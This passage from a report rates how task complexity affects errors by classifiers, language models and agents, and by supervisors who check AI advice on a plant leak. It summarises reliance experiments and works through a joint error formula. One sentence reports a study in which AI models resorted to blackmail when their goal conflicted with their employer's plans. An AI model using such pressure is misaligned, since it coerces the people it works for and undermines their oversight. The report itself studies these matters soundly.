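Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models the plan and all the facts they needed for a long series of simple steps. Accuracy on each step still fell as the series went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when the text they were reading included their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes in this way. An assessor should therefore count the steps an agent takes between checks, since a check that removes an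 error also keeps it out of later steps.

A fixed classifier takes one step, so links matter only if another system acts on its label.

### Change and time

When a tank's level is changing, a classifier or language model, like the supervisor, may answer from a reading that is out of date. The assessor should record how old the data will be when someone acts on the answer. The plant may also change over a longer period. If it replaces a pump, for example, the patterns that a classifier learned from the old one may no longer hold.

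Agents have to act while conditions change. In Gaia2, a 2025 test from Meta, messages and other events arrive while the agent is working. GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting had the best overall score, at 42%, but failed on the tasks that depended on timing. Newer agents may do better, but the result shows that a system can reason well and still act too slowly.

A language model can read twelve indications almost instantly, so time pressure mainly limits how much it can reason in writing before it answers. Two forum reports measured models that had to answer with no written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of questions and put GPT-5.5's 50% horizon at about three minutes of human time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between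 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model got nearly everything right. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, so subtracting these horizons from METR's would not show how much written reasoning adds.

The ratio of time needed to time available still works for an AI system if the assessor uses the system's own speed. If an agent needs six minutes to query the sensors and reason about the leak but has only four, the ratio is 1.5. The plant must then give it a quicker method and measure how many more errors that causes.

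### Missing information and conflicting goals

A classifier returns a label even when an input is missing, unless its designers have given it a way to decline. Language models also often answer when they lack information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested them on questions that had no answer or lacked a necessary fact. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. An agent could look for the missing fact, but Kwa and colleagues saw agents guess how a piece of software worked and read its manual only after an error.

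What a language model learned in training can affect which source it accepts when sources conflict. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned, but when given passages on both sides, they favoured the one that agreed with their training. If one sensor shows a leak and another does not, a model may therefore favour whichever reading is more usual.

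Conflicting goals are harder to test because a trade-off between safety and output may have no correct answer unless the instructions state which goal takes priority. In *IHEval* (Zhang et al., 2025), the best openly available model followed the higher-ranking instruction only 48% of the time when instructions conflicted. Stating that safety comes first greatly lowered the supervisor's estimated error probability, but it may help a language model less, so the plant should test whether the model follows the rule. For agents, there are demonstrations of failure but few error rates. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025), models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios where their assigned goal conflicted with their employer's plans. A classifier has no such conflict to resolve when it runs, because its designers have already decided how bad a missed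 leak is compared with a false alarm.

### Distance from the training data

Novelty matters for AI systems, but it has to be measured against the system's training data instead of a person's experience. A leak that is routine to one plant's operators may be new to a model trained on every published manual. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by closely following the procedure used to build the ImageNet test set. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, although people would have seen little difference between the two sets.

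*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) reports a similar effect in language. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Both messages take the same steps to decode, so a count of cues and acts would give them the same score. This gap may be much smaller in later models. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an assessor usually has to estimate how far a task is from that data, for example by checking whether the equipment, the fault and the wording of the alarms appear in public documents.

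### Context length and access to information

Human schemes have no measure equivalent to the length of a language model's context, which is all the text the model works from at once. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid a relevant fact in texts of different lengths and asked questions that shared few words with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% with short texts to 69.7% with texts of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A plant that gives a model its whole manual along with the twelve indications may therefore make the decision harder for the model. An assessor should record the length of everything the model receives and the length of the part the decision needs.

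A system may also lack information that anyone on the spot would have. One of the repairs to METR's own code involved writing simple comments in ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, but the agents failed in all 30 attempts, and a contractor took more than an hour and a half. The maintainers knew the code, and the instructions did not include that knowledge. In the control room, the supervisor may hear that a pump sounds wrong or remember that a valve sticks in cold weather. The assessor can list the information the supervisor would use and mark whether the system receives each item, can request it or cannot get it. If the decision depends on an item the system cannot get, a better model will not solve the problem.

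### The factors compared

The marks in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, much of which comes from older models. "Changed" means the factor carries over in a different form.

| Factor | Fixed classifier | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | Does not apply: the inputs are fixed | Changed: irrelevant cues do the most harm | Changed: as for a language model |
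| Number of options | Carries over, especially if labels are similar | Changed: guessing and order also matter | Carries over, with tools as options |
| Links between steps | Does not apply: there is one step | Carries over | Carries over |
| Change during the task | Changed: old data, and drift since training | Changed: old data | Carries over |
| Time available | Does not apply: it answers almost at once | Changed: a limit on written reasoning | Changed: a limit on reasoning and actions |
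| Missing or conflicting information | Changed: it returns a label anyway | Carries over | Carries over for missing information; lacking evidence for conflicts |
| Conflicting goals | Does not apply: designers set the priorities | Changed: tested only where instructions have a ranking | Lacking evidence on error rates |
| Novelty | Changed: distance from the training data | Changed: distance from the training data | Changed: distance from the training data |

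## How complexity changes reliance on AI and error

The types of emergency that people find hard will often be hard for a language model too, so the supervisor may get her worst advice when she most wants help. Researchers expect complexity to make people rely on advice more and to make wrong advice harder to catch. A plant should offer advice on its hardest decisions if the need for help matters more than the difficulty of checking the advice, but otherwise those are the decisions where advice is most dangerous.

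Relying on advice can improve accuracy even for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI system is right two-thirds of the time, its errors are unrelated to the person's, and the person switches to its answer in half of the cases where only one of them is right. Someone who would be right 40% of the time alone gains 20 percentage points by switching from wrong answers to right ones and loses 7 by switching from right to wrong, ending at 53%. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone gains 10 points and loses 12, ending at 68%. More switching on hard tasks is therefore not a mistake in itself, so an experiment has to count the two kinds of switches separately.

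### Planning a trip alone

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, tested how complexity and uncertainty affect reliance on AI. They recruited 258 people online to choose the routes that took the least time and money. Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, gives the detailed results. Each person planned three trips with four, eight or twelve constraints, such as fares and traffic. Half planned trips that left at once and saw exact values, while the rest planned trips two weeks away and saw ranges and probabilities. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on two trips out of three at every level of complexity, so differences in its accuracy cannot explain any change in reliance.

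| Average result | Four constraints | Eight | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Switches to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Switches when the AI is right and the person is wrong | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Final accuracy | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The results support both expectations. People with twelve constraints were about twice as likely to take good advice as people with four, and much less likely to resist bad advice. The differences in the last four rows were statistically significant. However, the figures for resisting bad advice are based on only one decision per person.

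Switching nearly doubled, but final agreement with the AI did not rise because people with more constraints disagreed with the AI more often in their first answers. If nobody moved away from the AI's answer after seeing it, the averages imply that about 54% of first answers matched the AI with four constraints and 32% with twelve. A researcher who recorded only final agreement would have concluded that complexity had no effect on reliance.

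People who faced eight or twelve constraints would have scored 0.67 by copying the AI every time, more than they scored using their own judgment. With four constraints, copying would have lowered their score. People also put little effort into considering the advice when the task was hard. With twelve constraints, they typically decided within about 20 seconds of seeing the AI's advice, less than two seconds per constraint, even though the display explained the AI's reasons in words and pictures.

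Uncertainty had a similar effect. When people saw ranges instead of exact values, they switched to the AI's answer more often (0.31 against 0.22), and their accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Uncertainty made people worse at settling disagreements with the AI when there were four or eight constraints, but better when there were twelve. Salimzadeh suggests that people facing the hardest trips handed the decision to the AI, which brought their accuracy close to the AI's. This helped because the AI was right more often than they were, and would have done harm with a weaker system.

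The experiment's levels of complexity also differed somewhat in uncertainty, because harder trips had more constraints that could change with time, such as weather. The constraints did not affect one another, so the experiment tested the effect of the number of cues but not of links between them. Each of the six groups had only about 43 people.

### Planning a trip in pairs

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) put 256 people into pairs and gave them a similar task with ten possible routes. Each person first chose alone, then discussed the choices with their partner in a chat. The pair then saw the AI's advice and agreed on a final answer. The AI was again right two times out of three.

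| Average result | Four constraints | Eight constraints | Exact values | Ranges and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each person's first answer | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of the pair's final answer | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Uncertainty hurt performance far more than extra constraints did, and it also lowered agreement with the AI. Pairs who saw ranges and probabilities followed the AI's advice in only 43% of cases, although it was right 67% of the time. They would have scored considerably higher by copying it, so their main problem may have been under-reliance. The paper's abstract also links complexity to more disagreement with the AI, but the difference between 0.56 and 0.51 was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

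Pairs improved on their first answers by 7 percentage points on tasks with eight constraints and by 3 points on tasks with four. These figures don't show that AI advice helps more on complex tasks, because every pair both talked and saw the advice, so the conversation could have produced the whole improvement. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also report that pairs were more efficient on complex tasks, meaning more accurate per minute. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since complex tasks took about as long as simple ones and the answers were less accurate.

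### The number of features and felt difficulty

Earlier experiments on the number of features gave mixed results. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked online workers to decide repeatedly whether to accept an AI's verdict on a product. The AI failed only on products with particular features, so workers could learn when to overrule it. They learned this less well when the products had more features. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked people to find a house that met either three or five requirements, and found no significant effect of complexity on how well people performed with the AI. Salimzadeh's explanation is that people got better with practice, which hid the difference. The range was also narrow, since three and five requirements are closer together than any two levels in the trip-planning experiment.

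Counting features may also miss what makes people seek help. Alison Parkes compared the objective complexity of a task with how difficult people felt it was, and found that the felt difficulty led them to rely on a decision aid. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and one by Chiang and Yin, whose participants relied more on an AI for unfamiliar cases because they thought they were doing worse on them. On this account, an experienced supervisor with twelve indications may recognise a leak and ignore the advice, while a novice with the same indications and advice may feel lost and follow it.

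People don't always agree with an AI more when a decision feels harder. Cao and Huang (2022) found that people looked at an AI's recommendation for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with it more. To predict reliance, an assessor should therefore count a decision's parts and ask people how hard it feels, but should also measure what they do with the advice.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

People may also judge an AI by which tasks it fails. For example, a supervisor who sees a system misread one steady gauge may stop trusting its advice about a leak. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought an AI was less accurate when it made mistakes on easy decisions.

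In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such mistakes also change behavior. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 US adults. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The bids measured reliance, because someone who expects the tool to fail should offer less.

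More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers also predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly (p = 0.16). Their third hypothesis was that the type of diagram would matter more after several errors, but it did not.

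The last hypothesis was that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two additional errors on hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents. One of the two tests supported it, but two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the 5-cent margin made the test easy to pass. The result is therefore weak evidence that errors on easy diagrams are especially harmful.

The experiment could have detected a difference of about 5 cents between easy and hard errors, so a smaller one may exist. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did reduce how useful people expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. An operator who is new to AI might therefore react more strongly to easy errors than a regular user would.

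A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth up to 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. The difference is 20 cents, but people's bids fell by only 6. People had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected less success than they had watched. Even so, they seem to have adjusted too little to the number of errors. The study measured only whether people would use the tool, and an operator who keeps using a system may still check its output.

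### Advice when the AI is unsure

Xu and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini on 122 of the questions about which the model was least confident, where human help should be most valuable. One form of assistance showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

When the model's preferred answer was right, the assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.213). The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions, and these questions account for about two-thirds of the total improvement. People benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and the assistance did little to help them overcome the model's mistakes.

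Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. Their written analysis somewhat supports this reading, since people fixed on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and used suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions. But average accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong, so the figures show a missing benefit more clearly than harm. To establish over-reliance, Xu and colleagues would need to show that people gave up correct answers they would otherwise have reached.

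The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by directing people to one claim in a long text. Another form of assistance split each question into parts and passed the parts the model had low confidence in to people. This assistance did not have the same gap between right and wrong answers. It helped with finding facts and reading long documents but not with detecting deception, because the parts covered what a conversation was about and never whether someone in it was being deceptive.

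These results concern questions that were hard for a model. Some were also complex for people, but the researchers did not vary complexity. The participants were not experts, and a chemist might catch errors in an answer to a chemistry question that most of them would miss.

### The work of checking

In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera gave the name "verification complexity" to how much information a person must gather and combine to find out whether an automated system is right. It can differ from the complexity of the original task. The supervisor may need all twelve indications to choose a procedure but only one camera image to confirm that a pipe is leaking. A single recommendation to "continue as normal" is easy to read but may take all twelve indications to verify.

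Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies from medicine and other fields in which people could have checked an automated system but made errors while using it. They found that people over-relied on automation even when they had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and the automation was complex to verify. Many researchers had believed that over-reliance occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the reviewers compared different studies, few of which had measured the errors against a control group without automation.

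In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues directly tested the effect of complexity with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students worked on simple and complex patient cases in a simulated prescribing system, which gave correct warnings about dangerous prescriptions, incorrect warnings or none. They could look up any medicine in a drug reference.

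Correct warnings cut the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38 percentage points in simple cases and 39 in complex cases, compared with no warnings. When the system failed to warn of an error, the share who missed it rose by 33 points in simple cases and 27 in complex ones. False alarms misled 66% of students in simple cases and 52% in complex ones. Complexity had no significant effect on over-reliance, and the raw differences were the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

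A 2018 analysis by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that the complex cases took more mental effort. But students who missed errors reported less effort than those who caught them, which suggests that they were not trying hard enough, rather than that they were overloaded. In a 2019 analysis, fewer students looked up the relevant medicine when the system gave wrong advice than when it gave none, and those who did not look it up made more errors.

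The drug reference may explain why complexity mattered so little. A complex patient case makes prescribing harder, but a student can check a warning by opening one page of the reference. The cases therefore probably differed more in task complexity than in verification complexity. The trip planners had no such reference and could check the AI's route only by comparing the routes again. If this explanation is right, giving people a quick, independent check can prevent complexity from increasing over-reliance, although it won't ensure that they use it.

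### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation could reduce verification complexity by showing people where to look. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which exit a maze led to, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On large mazes, which took more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI marked its proposed path than when it gave only the answer. On small mazes, which people could easily solve without help, marking the path made little difference.

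Zhang and colleagues found almost the reverse. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon and physician. Everyone saw the AI's answer from the start, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The researchers analysed only 14 biographies, all of which the AI got wrong.

To measure difficulty, they used the share a of people who chose the most popular answer without any AI:

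difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The difficulty score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers spread evenly over the five professions. If 84% of people choose "surgeon", the score is 0.2, and if only 52% do, it is 0.6. The reading takes about the same work in both cases, so a count of cues would not distinguish them. The score does not measure whether the most popular answer is right.

Agreement with the AI's wrong answer rose steeply with difficulty. In the fitted model, each 0.1 increase in difficulty roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree. Highlights reduced agreement on easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as difficulty rose. On the hardest biographies, agreement was slightly higher with highlights than without. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use explanations like these highlights to check the AI only if they already have a good idea of the answer.

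Part of the rise probably comes from ambiguity rather than reliance, since some people will choose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it when a biography fits two professions. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the results with answers given without AI. Seeing the AI's answer increased agreement with it at every level of difficulty, but the increases with and without highlights did not differ significantly. The evidence that advice misleads people is therefore stronger than the evidence that highlights protect them on easy decisions.

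The two studies can both be right because the explanations they tested show different things. Anyone can trace a marked path and see whether it goes through a wall. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but not whether "surgeon" is correct. This argument comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023), which proposes that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the answer. A system that cites a falling tank level gives the supervisor something to check on the panel, while one that reports only how heavily it weighted the tank level does not.

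In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. People who saw the calculation were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

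Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results in their review of 22 studies of whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Seven studies reported that explanations or other measures helped people do this, five reported that they made people worse at it, and six found no clear effect.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments made decisions harder in quite different ways. A dash means that the available results do not separate the effect.

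| Experiment | What made decisions harder | Moving towards the AI's answer | Resisting wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, alone | More constraints | More switching, similar final agreement | Fell | Fell |
| Trips, alone | Uncertain values | More switching, lower final agreement | No clear change | Fell |
| Trips, pairs | More constraints | No clear change in final agreement | – | Fell |
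| Trips, pairs | Uncertain values | Lower final agreement | – | Fell |
| House search | Five requirements instead of three | – | – | No clear change |
| Biographies | Closer choice between professions | – | Fell | Fell where the AI was wrong |
| Prescribing | More complex patient cases | – | No clear change | – |

Extra constraints give people more to read, which they can handle with time and effort. A close choice between professions leaves them unsure after they have read everything, and more time and effort may not settle it. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, one from variability in the outcome itself, such as traffic in two weeks' time, and the other from gaps in an AI system's knowledge. The trip planners faced the first kind, which neither they nor the AI could remove. But if a system's advice is unreliable because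 its training data contained no similar leak, an experienced supervisor may be able to supply the missing knowledge.

The trip planners also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the people reading biographies saw it from the start. The time-pressure experiments suggested that people tend to stay near the first answer they see, so the same rise in complexity could produce different levels of reliance in the two studies.

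In most of these experiments, the researchers also set how often the AI was wrong. Keeping its accuracy constant is a good way to isolate the person's reaction, but AI systems usually make more mistakes on harder tasks, so people can accept more errors even when their rate of over-reliance stays the same. Suppose people accept half of all wrong advice whatever the difficulty. If the system is wrong on 10% of easy decisions and 40% of hard ones, they will accept 5 wrong answers in every 100 easy decisions and 20 in every 100 hard ones.

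*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, August 2026) builds this pattern into a simulation that uses no human data. Four hundred simulated users repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. The over-reliance score weights unchecked answers by how wrong they are. It rises from 0.07 on easy tasks to 0.28 on hard ones with a poor AI, and from 0.03 to 0.12 with a good AI.

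The simulation can't confirm that difficulty causes over-reliance in people, because its equations already make the AI less accurate, errors harder to detect and checking more demanding as tasks get harder. Its more useful result is that over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when simulated users could see others accept answers without checking and this made them more willing to do the same. Nobody has yet tested this with a team of operators, but the result suggests that experiments on one person at a time could underestimate over-reliance.

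The choice of participants limits all these findings. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A novice trip planner can only compare the numbers on the screen, whereas an experienced supervisor might notice that a recommendation makes no sense for her plant. Experts could therefore catch more errors on complex decisions. They could also over-rely on the system for other reasons, such as having seen it be right many times.

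Finally, the information in these experiments did not change while people were deciding, as was true of nearly all of the 127 studies in the earlier survey. Wrong advice would probably be harder to catch if the information kept changing, but these experiments did not test that.

### Effects that recur

The most consistent result is that complexity and uncertainty make people less accurate, and that AI advice does not restore the lost accuracy. Only the house-search study found no such effect, and its two complexity levels were close together. In the harder trip-planning conditions, people with AI advice usually scored lower than the AI would have alone.

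There is also fairly good evidence that people resist wrong advice less as decisions get harder, if they have no quick way to check it. This happened with trips and biographies, and marked paths reduced the problem in large mazes. The main exception is the prescribing experiment, where people could always check a drug reference in one step. No experiment has varied task complexity and verification complexity separately in the same group of people, so the idea that easy checking explains this exception remains a hypothesis.

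The evidence that people rely on advice more when they need it is weaker. People who had already answered switched their answers more often on harder trips, but their final agreement with the AI did not rise, and pairs facing uncertain values agreed with it less. Whether complexity appears to increase reliance therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure switching or final agreement.

What people say about an AI system does not reliably predict how they will use it. The trip planners reported the same trust at every level of complexity, although their behavior changed. People reading biographies agreed with the AI's mistakes most on hard decisions, but did not report thinking more about the AI on those decisions. In the diagram study, the mismatch was reversed, with errors on easy tasks lowering expectations but barely affecting bids. Finding out whether a plant's supervisors over-rely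 on advice about leaks would require giving them some wrong advice in a simulator and counting how often they accept it.

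## Rating a decision that a human supervises

How often the supervisor accepts wrong advice depends partly on how she checks it. The assessor therefore has to rate the leak for the supervisor alone, the AI system alone, and the supervisor checking the AI.

### Filling in the sheet

Suppose the AI system is a language model that receives the twelve indications as text. Within a minute, it recommends a procedure, gives a confidence score and writes a short explanation that cites four of the indications. When it works alone, other software carries out the procedure it chose. The plant's instructions put safety ahead of output.

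The supervisor can check the recommendation by working out her own answer from the panel, or she can read only what the AI has produced. These tasks are so different that each needs its own column:

| Factor | Supervisor alone | AI alone | Supervisor works out her own answer, then compares | Supervisor reads only the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Choice of three procedures | Choice of three procedures | Choice of three, then accept or reject | Accept or reject |
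| Cues | 12 | 12, plus any irrelevant text | 15 | 3 |
| Links | 3 indications to read together | The same 3 | The same 3, plus her answer against the AI's | The recommendation and its explanation |
| Changes | 2 values | 2 values, which may be old when it acts | 2 values, and advice that may be out of date | None that she can see |
| Time needed ÷ time available | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 | 11 ÷ 10 = 1.1 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
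| Options (number, similarity, reversibility) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, unknown, 1 |
| Missing information | None if the sensors work | Sounds, and local knowledge such as a valve that sticks | How the AI weighed the indications | All 12 indications |
| Goal conflict | Safety against output, with safety first | The same, if tests show that it follows the ranking | Safety against output, with safety first | Hidden inside the recommendation |

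A supervisor who works out her own answer has to consider fifteen cues, the original twelve plus one each for the recommendation, the confidence score and a simple explanation, so her check is more complex than the original decision. The check takes 11 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, so she will miss the ten-minute deadline about 69% of the time.

Reading only the AI's output looks like the easiest task on the sheet only because the supervisor has stopped checking the plant itself. She might notice an explanation that contradicts the recommendation, but she could not tell that the sensor in the cooling tank had drifted.

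The confidence score may not help her much either. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and compared the confidence it reported with how often its answers agreed, as two measures of its confidence. They kept the more accurate measure and adjusted it to match the model's record. Even then, the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. A larger model may do better, but a plant should test this before telling supervisors to rely on the score.

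An assessor can show the problem by recording how many cues come from the plant instead of the AI. The count is 12 out of 15 when the supervisor works out her own answer and 0 out of 3 when she reads only the output. She could compromise by spending four minutes reading the output and the four plant indications it cites. She would then have seven cues, four of them from the plant, but would miss a fault that showed up only in the other eight plant indications.

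These ratios assume that the procedure doesn't start until she agrees. If the AI starts it by itself after four minutes, checking the four cited indications has a ratio of 1.0, which leaves her no spare time. Reading only the output has a ratio of 0.5. It is the only check that leaves her spare time, but it is also the least informative.

### The joint error formula

The chance that a supervised decision ends up wrong is:

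P(wrong) = P(AI wrong) × a + P(AI right) × b

Here a is the chance that the final decision is wrong when the AI is wrong, and b is the chance that it is wrong when the AI is right. A decision that comes too late counts as wrong.

a is usually higher than the rate of over-reliance, because a supervisor who rejects a wrong procedure can still choose another wrong one. For example, if the supervisor accepts half of the AI's wrong recommendations and chooses badly after a fifth of her rejections, a is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. b mostly reflects under-reliance.

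Suppose that the AI is wrong in 5% of leaks, a is 0.6 and b is 0.04. These values are illustrative, and they suit the four-minute check better than the 11-minute one, which would often be late. The result is:

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.030 + 0.038 = 0.068

The AI alone would be wrong in only 0.05 of cases, or 50 of every 1,000 leaks. The supervisor corrects 20 of those mistakes but introduces 38 of her own by overturning correct advice. She rarely does this, but the AI is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so she has many more chances to overturn correct advice than to fix a mistake.

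Now suppose the leaks are harder, the AI gets 15% of them wrong, and a rises to 0.8. The result is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.154, again slightly worse than the AI alone.

Nobody has measured a or b for this kind of decision. False alarms misled 52% to 66% of the medical students in the prescribing experiment, so 0.6 is a plausible value of a for beginners, though experienced supervisors could do much better.

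### When checking begins to help

Checking gives fewer errors than the AI alone if:

a < 1 − b × P(AI right) ÷ P(AI wrong)

It should also give fewer errors than the supervisor alone, or the plant would do better without the AI. The earlier estimate for her, based on the NRC's tables, was 0.055, but it assumed that she needed six minutes on average. If she needs seven minutes on average, with the same spread, she runs out of time more often and the estimate rises to 0.097.

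| | AI wrong in 5% of leaks | AI wrong in 15% of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Supervisor alone | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Supervisor checking the AI | 0.068 (a = 0.6) | 0.154 (a = 0.8) |
| Checking beats the AI alone if | a is below 0.24 | a is below 0.77 |
| Checking beats the supervisor alone if | a has any value | a is below 0.42 |

With the more accurate AI, the supervisor's checking reduces errors only if she corrects more than three-quarters of the AI's mistakes. With the less accurate one, she needs to correct only about a quarter to improve on the AI alone, but unless she corrects more than 58%, she would do better to decide without it.

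If b stays at 0.04 and the AI is wrong in less than about 3.8% of leaks, checking causes more errors than it prevents, even if the supervisor catches every mistake. A plant with a very accurate system should therefore try to lower b, for example by asking the supervisor to name the indication that contradicts the AI before she overrules it. This could also discourage her from rejecting wrong advice, so the plant would have to measure a again.

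The formula counts every error equally, which may be wrong for a dangerous plant. Suppose letting an AI mistake through is ten times as bad as overturning right advice, which might only cause an unnecessary shutdown. If the AI is wrong in 5% of leaks, the weighted error is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 for the AI alone and 10 × 0.030 + 0.038 = 0.338 with checking. Checking is then well worth having, although it increases the number of errors. An assessor should agree on the weights with the plant's operators before calculating a, because otherwise it is tempting to choose weights that justify the existing arrangement.

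### Choosing how to supervise

With the AI's output in front of her, the supervisor could read all twelve indications and decide in eight minutes. Her ratio would be 0.8, but she would be late about 16% of the time. Sounding the alarm two minutes earlier would give her more time and reduce that to about 2%. It would probably also cause more false alarms, because a more sensitive alarm also reacts to harmless changes.

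The evidence that time reduces over-reliance is mixed. In the alien experiment, over-reliance on advice shown first was 0.59 with clocks and 0.41 without them. The same change in a would lower the joint error from 0.068 to 0.059, still above the AI's 0.05. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people with less time to weigh the advice followed it less. Extra time therefore helps most when the supervisor has a specific use for it, such as reading the other eight indications.

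A supervisor who watches AI systems in fewer units is more likely to have time to check each decision. If each check takes four minutes and two units raise an alarm together, she needs eight of her ten minutes. With three alarms she needs twelve, so at least one decision will go unchecked or come too late. To assign fewer units to each supervisor, the plant would have to pay for another supervisor on every shift.

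This calculation shows when checking becomes impossible, but there is little evidence on whether a smaller caseload makes people check better. Lyell and Coiera found over-reliance even among people with only one task. A plant should therefore use the ratio to set a maximum caseload, but should not assume that a supervisor well below that maximum will catch the AI's mistakes.

**A second reviewer.** The effect of a second person depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that both reviewers have the values of a and b used above, that they err independently, and that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation goes on to choose correctly. For an AI that is wrong in 5% of leaks, the results are:

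| Arrangement | a | b | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.068 |
| Two reviewers, and either can block the AI | 0.36 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to overrule the AI | 0.84 | 0.0016 | 0.044 |

Letting either reviewer block the AI catches more of its mistakes but also overturns more right advice, so total errors rise. Requiring both reviewers to agree before blocking it catches fewer mistakes but overturns less right advice, and does slightly better than the AI alone. If AI mistakes are weighted ten times as heavily, letting either reviewer block the AI is better, at 0.25 against 0.42.

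Real reviewers would not err independently if they saw the same recommendation and the same misleading gauge. There is some evidence that combining people's answers helps when they work separately. In the study by Xu and colleagues, individuals without AI help were right 43.5% of the time, while the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. However, the majority did no better than individuals on two of the three deception-detection tests. A second reviewer also adds a salary and takes time to brief, and the plant needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers still disagree at the deadline.

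In the alien experiment, answering before seeing the advice seemed to help people who heavily over-relied on it when the puzzles were hard, although that comparison was small and exploratory. For the leak, a full first answer raises the total time to 11 minutes.

She could instead give a provisional answer based on the three indications she has to read together. That would take about two and a half minutes, and checking the AI's output against the four indications it cites would take another four minutes. The ratio would be 0.65. She would form her own opinion before seeing the AI's, though from only a quarter of the indications. Nobody has tested this shorter version, and a supervisor might defend a hasty first answer too strongly.

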